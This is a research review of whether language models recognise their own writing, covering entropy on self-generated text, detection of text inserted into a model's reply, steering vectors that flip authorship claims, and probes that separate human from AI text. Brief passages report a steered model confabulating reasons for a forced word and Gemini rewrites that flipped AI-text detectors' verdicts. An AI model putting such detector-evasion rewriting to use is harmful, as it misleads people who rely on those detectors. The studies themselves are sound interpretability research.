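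Even a model's own words can raise its entropy if they don't fit what it was about to write. Asked to "think of a food", the assistant-tuned Llama chose the same food far more often than the base model did, so it seems to settle on a topic before its first word. The researchers then started its reply to that request with "Haggis is", an opening the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the request about haggis. This happened in all eight subject areas tested, and the base model showed the reverse. The entropy signal therefore depends on both who wrote the words and what the model planned to write in that reply.

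### Which models show the effect

Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no gap between their own text and other models' text, but the gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The other texts always came from the same five large models, so small models' answers were compared with better ones, which could have hidden a small effect.

By contrast, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on the assistant-tuned Llama's answers as on the other chatbots' answers, and the chat markup made only a modest difference. However, the base model had not written any of these answers, so none were on-policy for it. OLMo-3 32B provides a better test because its developers released a version from each stage of training, and each version read its own answers. The table compares each version's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the five chatbots'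 answers.

| Version of OLMo-3 32B | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No chat markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After preference optimization | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap |

The effect appears during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from texts it did not write, so a model doesn't need to train on its own output to respond differently to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop as one explanation. In their account, post-training makes the model more confident during the assistant's turn, so its replies contain fewer surprising words, and reading those replies makes it more confident still.

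None of these comparisons includes a human answer, so the lack of a different reaction to one AI's text than to another's doesn't show that base models fail to distinguish human from AI text. ChatGPT's answers, for example, are more predictable to GPT-2 Small than human ones in about nine pairs out of ten. To test this with entropy, researchers would need to collect human answers to the same 20 questions and measure the base model's entropy on those answers, on AI answers and on its own.

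### How surprise changes the next prediction

To find out what lowers the entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed text and measured how the model's next prediction changed. They repeated this with 20 tokens for each text, from the model's first choice to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise, so S − H is how far that surprise exceeds its expected value. The slope a was similar for the base model on web text and for the assistant-tuned model both on web text and in a chat. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat.

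Suppose a is 0.3 and the entropy is 1 nat. On web text, with β at zero, a token with a surprise of 2 nats raises the entropy to 1.3, and a token with a surprise of 0.1 lowers it to 0.73. A token exactly as surprising as expected leaves it unchanged. In a chat with β at −0.2, a token exactly as surprising as expected would lower the entropy to 0.8, and five in a row would lower it to 0.33.

The chat measurements were all taken at the first token of a reply, so the negative β may partly reflect how much the first word determines about the rest, and it might not hold throughout a reply. At that point, the model had read only the question and none of its own text. The experiment therefore does more to explain how a model could become more confident as it writes than how it recognizes its own writing.

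The base model also became more confident when it continued web text at a low temperature. Its entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unaltered, and rose at higher temperatures. One worry is that a predictor might drift towards an AI author as its own sentences accumulate. Llama's entropy showed no such drift at a temperature of 1, but entropy doesn't measure which author the model was predicting.

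Steering showed that the surprise encoded in Llama's activations affects its next prediction. The researchers sorted the activations by how surprising the latest token was, averaged them at each level of surprise, and pushed the model's activations towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. Doing the same with activations sorted by entropy had almost no effect. These activations clearly encoded the model's entropy, which reflects its confidence, but pushing them across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text.

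Llama also encodes surprise and entropy along one set of directions when it wrote the assistant's turns in a conversation, and along an almost unrelated set when a Qwen model wrote them. This is the study's closest result to an internal marker of a model's own text. But the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, so its replies probably also differed from Llama's in quality. Asvin G. and Lindsey also do not know how Llama computes the difference.

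Low entropy alone cannot identify a model's own text. Llama also has very low entropy when it reads the Declaration of Independence or well-known lines of Shakespeare, because it has memorized them. But when Asvin G. asked it in a later study whether it had written such texts, it gave a probability near zero. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes between unusually concentrated predictions in the assistant's role and internal mechanisms dedicated to that role. The entropy results are good evidence of concentrated predictions but much weaker evidence of dedicated mechanisms, because a model that has become confident in contexts resembling its own replies would produce most of these results without any variable for who is writing.

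### How models detect inserted text

Some models can also report that someone else wrote part of their reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the beginning of its answer. After it answered, they asked whether this had happened. When researchers had written the opening, the model gave a probability of 56 to 99% that the opening was not its own.

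Llama might detect an inserted opening by how surprising it is. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them later. To test the explanation, the researchers replaced Llama's stored results for the user's request, "Think of a food", with those for "Describe haggis". The probability of "inserted" fell below 1% in four of the five subject areas and to 16% in the fifth. When no opening had been inserted, the same replacement had the reverse effect, making Llama classify replies it had written freely as inserted.

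The change worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had processed the whole answer. They also split the effect of the change into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a part outside them. The first part alone did not change the verdict, and the second reproduced the full effect on the verdict. Llama apparently compared the topic of the answer with the topic it would have chosen, and only when it had to give a verdict. Such a check would probably miss inserted text on the expected topic.

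Lindsey had found something similar in Claude (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if he added a vector for "bread" to Claude's activations while it read the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding a vector for a random other word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the forced answer. Claude's judgment therefore depended at least in part on its earlier activations, not just on whether "bread" was a sensible reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are very unreliable.

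Accurate reports also seem to emerge at a different stage of training from the entropy effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could tell when researchers had added a concept to their activations. OLMo-3.1-32B could do this only after preference optimization. After supervised fine-tuning, it claimed to detect a concept more often when there was none. The entropy effect was already present in OLMo-3 at that stage, but the two tests differ too much for this to be strong evidence of separate mechanisms.

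The same study found a reason why models deny disturbances too often. In Gemma 3 27B, one set of internal features makes "no" the default answer, and the model can answer "yes" only if signs of a disturbance suppress those features. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied any disturbance even though its middle layers carried a clear signal of one, which faded in the final layers.

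A model's report about its internal state can be correct but contain little information. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that Qwen3-235B often noticed an added concept but named the wrong one, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". When they added the concept at certain layers, the model was as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a different model had received one as when asked about itself.

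Newer models can also detect inserted text in ordinary conversations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted arguments for options that a model normally rejects, such as blockbuster games over indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and none of its genuine replies. It often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often, but they did not consistently return to their usual preference at a higher rate. Style therefore seems to affect whether a model reports an insertion, and its existing preferences seem to affect what it writes next. In longer transcripts, some models also relied on leftover formatting tags and on whether a task had succeeded, which they could do without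 recognizing their own writing.

### A vector that controls claims of authorship

A third line of work looks for the internal state that leads a model to answer "I wrote this". Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, first tested how well the model recognizes its own text. When texts were shown one at a time, the assistant-tuned Llama 3 8B rated its own text as more likely to be its own than a human text in 52 to 66% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The base model stayed close to 50%. When shown two texts of equal length, the assistant-tuned model could still pick its own over a human one but mostly could not tell it from other chatbots' text.

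Llama did not simply choose the more predictable text. On one dataset, choosing the text with lower perplexity would have correctly identified Llama's own text in 99% of pairs with human text. Llama was right on 66% of single texts from that dataset, and its judgments of pairs had almost no correlation with perplexity.

The researchers then took 290 pairs of texts that Llama had judged correctly. They averaged its activations just before it answered, subtracted the average for the human texts from the average for its own, and removed directions linked to words such as "yes", "I" and "someone". Adding the resulting vector to the activations in layers 14 to 16 made Llama claim that it had written every text in the test, and subtracting the vector made it deny writing any of them, regardless of who had written them. Removing the vector altogether reduced the share of texts Llama claimed from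 about 50% to under 30%.

These interventions changed the model's answer regardless of the true author, so they may have affected only the answer. The researchers then added the vector only to the tokens of the text, not at the point where the model answers. Llama claimed the altered text as its own more often, and when it was shown two texts, the change could switch its choice to the altered one. The vector can therefore also affect how the model reads a text. But the vector represents more than authorship. With it added, Llama also said it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla.

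The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector may therefore track the assistant style that post-training rewards more than Llama's particular habits. Because Ackerman and Panickssery built the vector by contrasting Llama's text with human text, it could also combine a sign that a chatbot wrote the text with a sign that Llama itself did.

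The base model's activations also lay slightly further along this vector for Llama's texts than for the others. But their position along the vector did not predict the base model's answers, and removing the vector did not change them. The base model seems to encode something about assistant-like text but not use it to answer the question. Even in the assistant, the vector's activation on a text correlated only weakly with the answer, at about 0.1.

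### Comparing other personas with the Assistant

Asvin G. revisited the question in June 2026 using Llama-3.1-70B and one-sentence summaries of news articles. The assistant-tuned model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries, and a probability near zero to having written the human ones. For a separate set of 20 human summaries, the average probability was 0.16. The tuned model was also highly confident that it had written the base model's summaries.

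Llama seems to accept text that it might have written in its usual style. Its claims on base-model text suggest that it was not identifying the exact source, but it wasn't simply recognizing AI text either, because it gave only a 0.05 probability to summaries it had written as a pirate. The format may also have helped. If the human summaries were the highlights that come with this news dataset, they consisted of several short phrases, and a model could tell them from a single sentence by format alone.

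Asvin G. then had Llama write summaries in 22 roles and judge them in each of those roles and as the default Assistant. On average, the model claimed text written in the role it was playing as its own with a probability of 0.78. Two roles often differed in how likely they were to claim each other's text. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

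For roles far from the Assistant, the best predictor of these claims was the Assistant's entropy on a text minus the entropy of the role doing the judging. A pirate tends to claim a text if the model is more confident reading it as a pirate than as the Assistant, even if a dragon wrote it. Asvin G. proposes that the model performs something like a likelihood-ratio test:

log p(text | role) − log p(text | Assistant)

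This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, with the Assistant as the only alternative author. On this account, role instructions shift the model's activations away from the Assistant's, so the model can still use the Assistant as a reference for the comparison in every role.

The evidence for this is correlational, and Asvin G. says he did not test the mechanism directly. He also tried each of the 22 other roles as the reference in place of the Assistant. The Assistant ranked among the top three references for seven of the eight most distinctive roles, but between 15th and 22nd of 23 for roles similar to it. He found no standard reference for the Assistant's own judgments. A rule chosen by a role's distance from the Assistant predicted the claims of held-out roles with a correlation of 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation. All the texts came from Llama, so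 even if the test is real, it distinguishes between voices of one model and need not involve any comparison with human writing.

An earlier steering experiment on the same model gives causal evidence that entropy representations affect claims of authorship. Pushing Llama's activations one way along an entropy direction made it claim both its own summaries and human ones with a probability of 0.99, and pushing them the opposite way brought both probabilities down to 0.05. Most of the effect came from tokens before the summary. When Asvin G. changed only the activations on the summary itself, pushing either way made Llama deny writing its own text, but neither way made it claim human text. The intervention therefore seems to change how readily the model claims any text more than what it detects in the summary.

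## Whether activations encode machine authorship

A vector that makes Llama label a text as its own may track Llama's style, chatbot style in general, or both. Researchers train probes on texts by many people and many models to test whether activations separate AI text from human text more broadly.

### How a linear probe works

Fitting a linear probe leaves the language model itself unchanged. A logistic regression gives each number in a text's activation h a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

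p(AI | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the sum of each weight times the matching number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p(correct label) plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², on large weights. Without a penalty, thousands of weights could fit a few hundred texts by accident.

To score a new text, the researchers divide w by its length to get a direction, v = w / ‖w‖, and measure how far the text's activation lies along it:

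s = h · v

Suppose activations had only two numbers and training gave w = (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A text with h = (2, 1) would score 2.0 and one with h = (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2, so the probe would rank the first text as more AI-like.

Quaremba and colleagues fitted one probe to each layer of Llama-3-8B and averaged the probes' scores. A single probe fitted to all layers at once did about as well on familiar kinds of text and somewhat worse on new ones.

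### Results on Llama-3-8B

Llama-3-8B is a base model from April 2024, so its training data could include some chatbot text. Quaremba and colleagues plotted its activations for Wikipedia texts along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Human and AI texts overlapped in the first layer, but by layer 6 a straight line could separate most of them, and they stayed apart in later layers. The method chooses these directions without labels for human and AI text, so the difference between the two must be among the larger differences in that collection.

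The table gives the probes' AUCs on the four benchmarks where the researchers also tested Binoculars, again as a range across each benchmark's four parts. In the last two columns, the classifier had trained on a different part of the same benchmark, such as Reddit posts instead of news.

| Benchmark and what differs between its parts | Probes, same part | Probes, different part | RoBERTa, different part |
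|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL: domains | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.78–0.91 |
| MultiSocial: languages | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.64–0.85 |
| RAID: generators | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91–0.97 |
| TSM: Wikipedia writing tasks | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.74–0.85 |

Binoculars was often close to guessing on the Wikipedia tasks, so Llama's activations contain evidence that its token probabilities, at least as Binoculars combines them, do not reveal. Probes trained on English, German or Russian posts averaged an AUC of 0.87 on Chinese posts, which a list of suspicious English words could not have achieved. The probes could still have relied on cues that may carry over between languages, such as emoji, punctuation and post length.

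All these transfers were between parts of the same benchmark, which share a method of collecting texts. To compare benchmarks, Quaremba and colleagues measured the angles between the 16 directions at layer 16. The directions were very similar within each benchmark but only moderately similar across benchmarks. They state that they have not established a universal direction for AI text, because many other properties of a text can vary along with its authorship.

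The signal can't be faint, since the probe needs so few labeled texts. More flexible classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, did worse than the linear probe. The researchers take this as evidence that the boundary is close to flat, although flexible classifiers can also do worse because they overfit their training examples.

Probes also work on very small models. On the Wikipedia tasks, replacing Llama with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the AUC by at most 0.04, and replacing it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the AUC by at most 0.05. TinyLlama is nearly twice the size of the smallest Qwen model, but when Baidya and colleagues asked it who had written a text, its answers were close to chance.

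The probes were trained only on texts labeled "human" or "AI", but their scores also reflect how heavily an AI edited a text. Quaremba and colleagues compared each edited text with its original by meaning, shared words and number of changed characters, and the probe's score correlated strongly with all three. Using two thresholds to sort 200 texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, the probes classified about 85% correctly. They almost always recognized the fully generated texts, and most of their errors confused edited text with human text. If an AI rewrites half of a text's sentences, any measure of style will probably place the text between human and AI writing, so these intermediate scores don't require a concept of partial authorship.

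### The shape of AI text in activation space

Quaremba and colleagues also treated the activations as two clouds of points, with one point for each text, and compared their shapes. One of their four measures is anisotropy, the share of all the variation that lies along the cloud's main direction:

σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

Here σᵢ² is the amount of variation along direction i. A cloud of activations that varies equally in ten directions has an anisotropy of 0.1, and one with 80% of its variation in a single direction has an anisotropy of 0.8. In most middle and later layers, AI texts had higher anisotropy than human texts. They also had lower intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to describe a point's position among its neighbors. By two further measures, effective rank and entropy (of the activations, not of the model's next-token probabilities), the variation in AI text was spread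 over fewer directions.

These measures describe how texts differ from one another, so a narrow cloud means that AI texts are more alike. This fits the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found after post-training. The difference was sometimes smaller in collections that mix several generators or include attempts to evade detection, as one would expect if much of the difference comes from similarities among a single model's texts.

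The researchers suggest that a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of text because the activations for AI text form a narrower cloud. A narrower cloud alone isn't enough, because no flat boundary could separate a small cloud from a larger one surrounding it. The clouds must also have different centers, so the average AI text differs from the average human text.

### What the probes respond to

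A probe will use anything that separates the labels, including accidents of data collection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a public collection of human and GPT-3.5 text. A single internal feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to periods and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a period and the human texts in a space, and the probe used only the last token. An ordinary logistic regression had learned the same cue, and it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

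The probes on Llama-3-8B also read the last token, so they could have the same flaw. It is unlikely to explain much of their performance on the Wikipedia tasks. A telltale final token would already be detectable in the first layer, but a probe on that layer alone had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.63. Probes on activations averaged over the whole text, which dilutes any cue in the last token, still had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.96.

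Shallow cues probably matter more in DetectRL. When Quaremba and colleagues cut research abstracts to 25 characters, about four words, the probes still had an AUC of 0.85. Text that short can contain little more than a habitual phrase such as "This paper presents".

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to see what a classifier relies on. This small network learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction, called a feature, is active on only a small share of text, so people can work out what it responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

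Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, a base model that Google released in 2024. They looked for features that mark AI text across many subjects and generators. The strongest responded to needlessly complicated sentences, assertive claims, long-winded introductions, repetition and formality. Others marked AI text in only one domain, for example by responding to excessive detail in writing about finance or invented facts in Wikipedia-style articles. AI text was hardest to detect in student essays and customer reviews.

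The two most general features worked well on text from modern chatbots and from OPT, a family of older base models, so they don't track chatbot style alone. But they did worse than chance on text from Flan and T0, two older model families, so they probably don't track machine authorship itself.

The descriptions of the features are also uncertain. To describe them, Kuznetsov and colleagues read example texts and had GPT-4o compare outputs after they strengthened a feature while the model generated text. Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, describes the feature they link to complicated sentences as responding to mathematical expressions, and the one they link to assertive claims as responding to keywords about diabetes.

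In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions more carefully. For each feature of Gemma-2-2B, a Gemini model wrote a description, then used it to predict how strongly new documents would activate the feature. The researchers could then build detectors using only the features with accurate descriptions. Their main training set had 610,000 English texts, including AI text from 41 models. The table gives AUCs for three detectors trained on this set without restricting them to accurately described features.

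| Detector | Similar texts | New texts, set 1 | New texts, set 2 | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, retrained as a detector | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Features of the unchanged Gemma-2-2B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Counts of 930 features of grammar and style | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Retraining Gemma made it almost perfect on texts like those used in the retraining, but a detector using the original model's features did better on all other texts. So training a base model to predict text had already produced features that distinguish most AI text from human text, and they worked much better than counts of grammar and style. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the base model learned features of AI text during its original training. Their own inspection gives some reason to doubt this, because the detector's most important features responded largely to subject and source,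 such as HTML code and the standard wording of software licenses.

One feature comes close to a concept of AI. After the researchers adjusted the autoencoders, but not Gemma itself, to texts from the detection task, the top feature responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model". Such phrases explicitly identify the author as an AI, so the feature doesn't show that Gemma recognizes AI authorship in ordinary prose.

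The researchers also trained detectors on scientific peer reviews, where the features were even narrower. In the version built on a retrained Gemma, a double colon after a bold heading appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The word "thorough" marked reviews by Llama. Signs of a human reviewer included the word "seems" in statements of opinion and sentences that start with "I". All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on these reviews, including the one that counted only features of grammar and style.

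The researchers tested whether the features determine the verdicts by having Gemini rewrite AI texts. A plain request to sound more human changed the verdict on at most 8.7% of them. When Gemini received a list of the active features and revised each text three times, the verdict changed for 60 to 100%. This is good evidence about what the detectors use, but it does not show whether Gemma uses the same features together when it predicts text.

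### Models from before ChatGPT

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B both came out after ChatGPT, so a successful probe on either could reflect something the model learned from AI text. A cleaner test uses a model that was not trained on chatbot text, such as GPT-2. A probe that works on that kind of model must rely on more general properties, like formality, repetition or predictable wording.

In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) ran most of their tests on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a base model from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They averaged the model's activations over all tokens in each text and used logistic regression to find one direction per layer that separated AI-written from human-written texts. They then scored each text at each layer by how closely its average activation pointed along that direction, and combined the scores from all the layers with a second logistic regression.

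When the training and test texts came from the same domain of DetectRL, the detector's AUC was at least 0.999. When the domains differed, the AUC averaged 0.92 and fell to 0.82 for a detector trained on stories and tested on news. In a test of transfer between benchmarks, the detector was trained on 500 human texts and versions of them that GPT-3.5 had polished. On two other benchmarks, it then outperformed every method it was compared with, including Binoculars and trained versions of RoBERTa.

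*RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a related method, mainly on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. It paired human and AI texts, subtracted the activations of one from the other, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. It then scored each text by its average position along this direction over tokens and layers. The difference between human and AI text became clear only after about 20 tokens and was largest from layer 11 onwards. The detector averaged 95% on text by ChatGPT, Claude, PaLM and Llama 2, including models whose text it had not been trained on.

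This number, which Chen and colleagues call an AUC, probably measures accuracy after they set a threshold on the training texts. It can't be an AUC in the usual sense, because the figure for Binoculars on ChatGPT's texts varied between 92 and 99% depending on the training set, even though Binoculars requires no training.

Both teams repeated their tests with other models, so models can be compared by age. The table includes only base models. RepreGuard's column averages over five training sets, and SV-Detect's gives the average AUC on domains the detector had not trained on. The two columns come from different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

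| Model | Released | RepreGuard | SV-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2021 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2021 | 0.87 | – |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 0.81 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 0.93 | – |
| Gemma-7B | 2024 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 0.95 | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2025 | – | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | – | 0.98 |

GPT-J also dates from before ChatGPT, and RepreGuard worked better on it than on the newer Falcon-7B and Gemma-7B. GPT-Neo's score of 0.50 is more likely due to the method than to a lack of information in an old model, because SV-Detect found plenty of that information in the same model on the same benchmark. The direction in which differences vary most need not be the one that best separates the classes. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tried directions of that kind, performance on some transfers between domains also fell almost to chance.

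In SV-Detect, the newer models outperformed GPT-Neo despite being smaller. Exposure to AI text may have helped them, but they also had more and better training data of every kind. Post-training made little consistent difference. RepreGuard scored higher with the assistant-tuned version in five of seven pairs, while SV-Detect transferred slightly better with the base version of Qwen3.

These results show that a probe can separate AI from human text even when the model has no concept of AI authorship, but they don't show that newer models lack one. A direct test would be to train two copies of a base model on the same data, except with all AI text removed for one of them, and then probe both on human and AI texts matched for formality, subject and predictability. If the probe could separate the texts only in the copy trained on AI text, that copy would have learned something specific to machine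 writing from its training data.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also translated their directions into words by passing them through each model's last step, which normally turns activations into scores for the next token. In GPT-Neo, Qwen3 and both versions of Gemma 3, the AI end of the direction corresponded to words such as "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing". The human end corresponded to casual words such as "anyway" and "basically", most clearly in the three newer models. GPT-Neo therefore encoded much the same contrast between polished and casual language as the newer models, even though only they could have been trained on chatbot text.

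The words at the human end also include the British spellings "organise", "analysed" and "programme", while the AI end includes the American spellings "color", "behaviors" and "favorable". DetectRL takes its human news articles from the BBC, so the direction probably reflects, in part, the difference between British and American spelling. A detector with this flaw could rate an American journalist's writing as slightly more machine-like than a British journalist's.

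### Information the model may not use

Simple counts of visible features explain some of what the probes find. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained a classifier on cues such as dashes, formal connectives and leftover fragments of prompts. Its AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL and 0.76 to 0.82 on a benchmark with many AI-edited texts. The directions in GPT-Neo scored 0.09 to 0.24 higher, but a short list of hand-picked cues is a weak baseline. On Laubrock's German texts, classifiers that saw only short sequences of words also separated human from AI writing well, and a direction learned from news articles tended to score human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

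Even when activations contain information about authorship that word counts don't, the model may never combine it to identify whether a human or a machine wrote the text. A language model is likely to encode formality, genre and spelling because each helps it predict the next word. A probe can combine these features to classify authorship even if no later layer of the model does.

Testing whether a later layer uses such a direction requires intervening on the model. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva call their directions "steering vectors" but use them only to classify texts. Quaremba and colleagues leave the causal role of their direction to future work.

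## Why a model can encode authorship and still answer wrongly

A model can answer wrongly when asked who wrote a text, even though a probe can use its activations to separate human from AI text. In November 2026, Laubrock measured both the models' answers and the probes' ability to separate the texts in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, each as a base model and after post-training.

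### Three German collections and one question

The first collection contains 300 chat messages, each cut to 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239 on the same topics when prompted for a message to a private group chat. For many of these, the prompt also included the student's other messages as a style guide, and the models revised their text after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. The second collection has 103 newspaper segments, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4, but they come from only 14 articles. The third pairs the summaries of 119 textbook chapters with summaries by ChatGPT.

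Every model received the same German question, which asked whether a human had written the text or an AI had generated it. Laubrock scored each text by

log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

"KI" is the German abbreviation for AI, and "Mensch" means human. The table gives d' for three ways of judging the texts. For the answers, it shows the range across the six models.

| Texts | Word-frequency classifier | Probes (median) | Base models' answers | Assistant-tuned models' answers |
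|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | near the maximum of 3.14 | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | near the maximum of 3.73 | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The maximum depends on the number of texts. The probes did well on all three collections, but a classifier that only counted words did as well or better. A probe on the average of the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed the text, also reached 1.48 on the chats. The models therefore mostly encoded ordinary vocabulary and style. People could use such cues too. In a separate experiment, they told AI-written chat messages from human-written ones with an AUC of 0.82, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.3.

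The models' answers mostly did not reflect this information, and every base model ranked the chats at least slightly the wrong way round. All six models are small, and frontier models judge longer texts very accurately, so the problem may be weaker or absent in larger models. But GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own chat messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

### Why a misplaced threshold is not enough

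The models may be biased towards one answer, as many older chatbots were, and such biases change between model generations. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models from three generations judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts. The oldest models missed AI text, the next generation wrongly flagged human text as AI, and the newest were more balanced.

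Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" still tended to be stronger for the valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. The average preference was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold at which the answer would switch to "no". Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model.

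This remedy works only if AI texts tend to score higher than human texts, and a negative d' means that they score lower on average. Suppose a model's log-odds of "AI" are −2.0 and −2.4 for two human texts and −3.0 and −3.4 for two AI texts, so it calls all four human. Adding 2.7 to every score removes the lean towards "human", but now the model calls both human texts AI and both AI texts human. No constant can raise the AI texts' scores above the human texts' scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

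Villuri and colleagues also found reversals that changing the threshold couldn't fix. When Qwen3 4B had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", its AUC fell to 0.03 in one condition. They attribute this to the model mixing up what the letters meant. That explanation fits the authorship results less well, because "KI" and "Mensch" are ordinary German words for the two possible authors.

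Reversing the answers wouldn't be a general fix either. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on the chats and 0.68 on the textbook summaries, so reversing its answers would improve its results on the chats but worsen them on the summaries.

### Which properties the answers followed

To find out what the models were responding to, Laubrock measured 34 properties of the chat messages, such as word length, readability and the share of adjectives. He used these properties in two regressions, one to predict the true author and one to predict the model's answer. If a model weighted the properties sensibly, the two sets of predictions would correlate positively. After post-training, the correlations were between −0.49 and −0.61 for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus.

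These models tended to treat long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. But in this collection, the students' messages contained more adjectives and long words, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs, longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models' judgments may reflect an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. This is plausible because chatbots told to sound like friends in a group chat no longer write that way, and the known marks of AI writing change with each generation of models.

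Models tended to label formal, assistant-like text "AI", which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mistook their own style for human writing because it was familiar. The evidence that they rely on a stereotype is still only correlational, and OLMo 2 doesn't fit that explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, it weighted the properties mostly in the right direction when answering, with a correlation of 0.37.

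If the models hold a wrong belief about AI text, labeled examples should help. Two examples barely helped, but 16 reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, four examples mainly moved the threshold and changed the ranking little. Here the examples improved the ranking, so they must have changed which properties the models used as evidence of an AI author.

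### What post-training changed

Assistant-tuned models separated human from AI text less well than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons using the same prompt. The average change in d', which measures this separation, was −0.34 across the six model families, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. When two more wordings of the prompt were included, the average change was −0.29. Labeled examples didn't close the gap. With 16 of them, the base version of Gemma 3 4B reached a d' of 0.48 on the chats, while the assistant-tuned version reached −0.27.

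The effect of post-training varies a lot around the average. Putting the question before the text changed the measured effect in a single comparison by 0.30 on average, while the typical effect of post-training was 0.43. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three wordings. There is reasonable evidence that post-training tends to make small models worse at this task, but it isn't enough to predict how post-training will affect a particular model on a particular kind of text.

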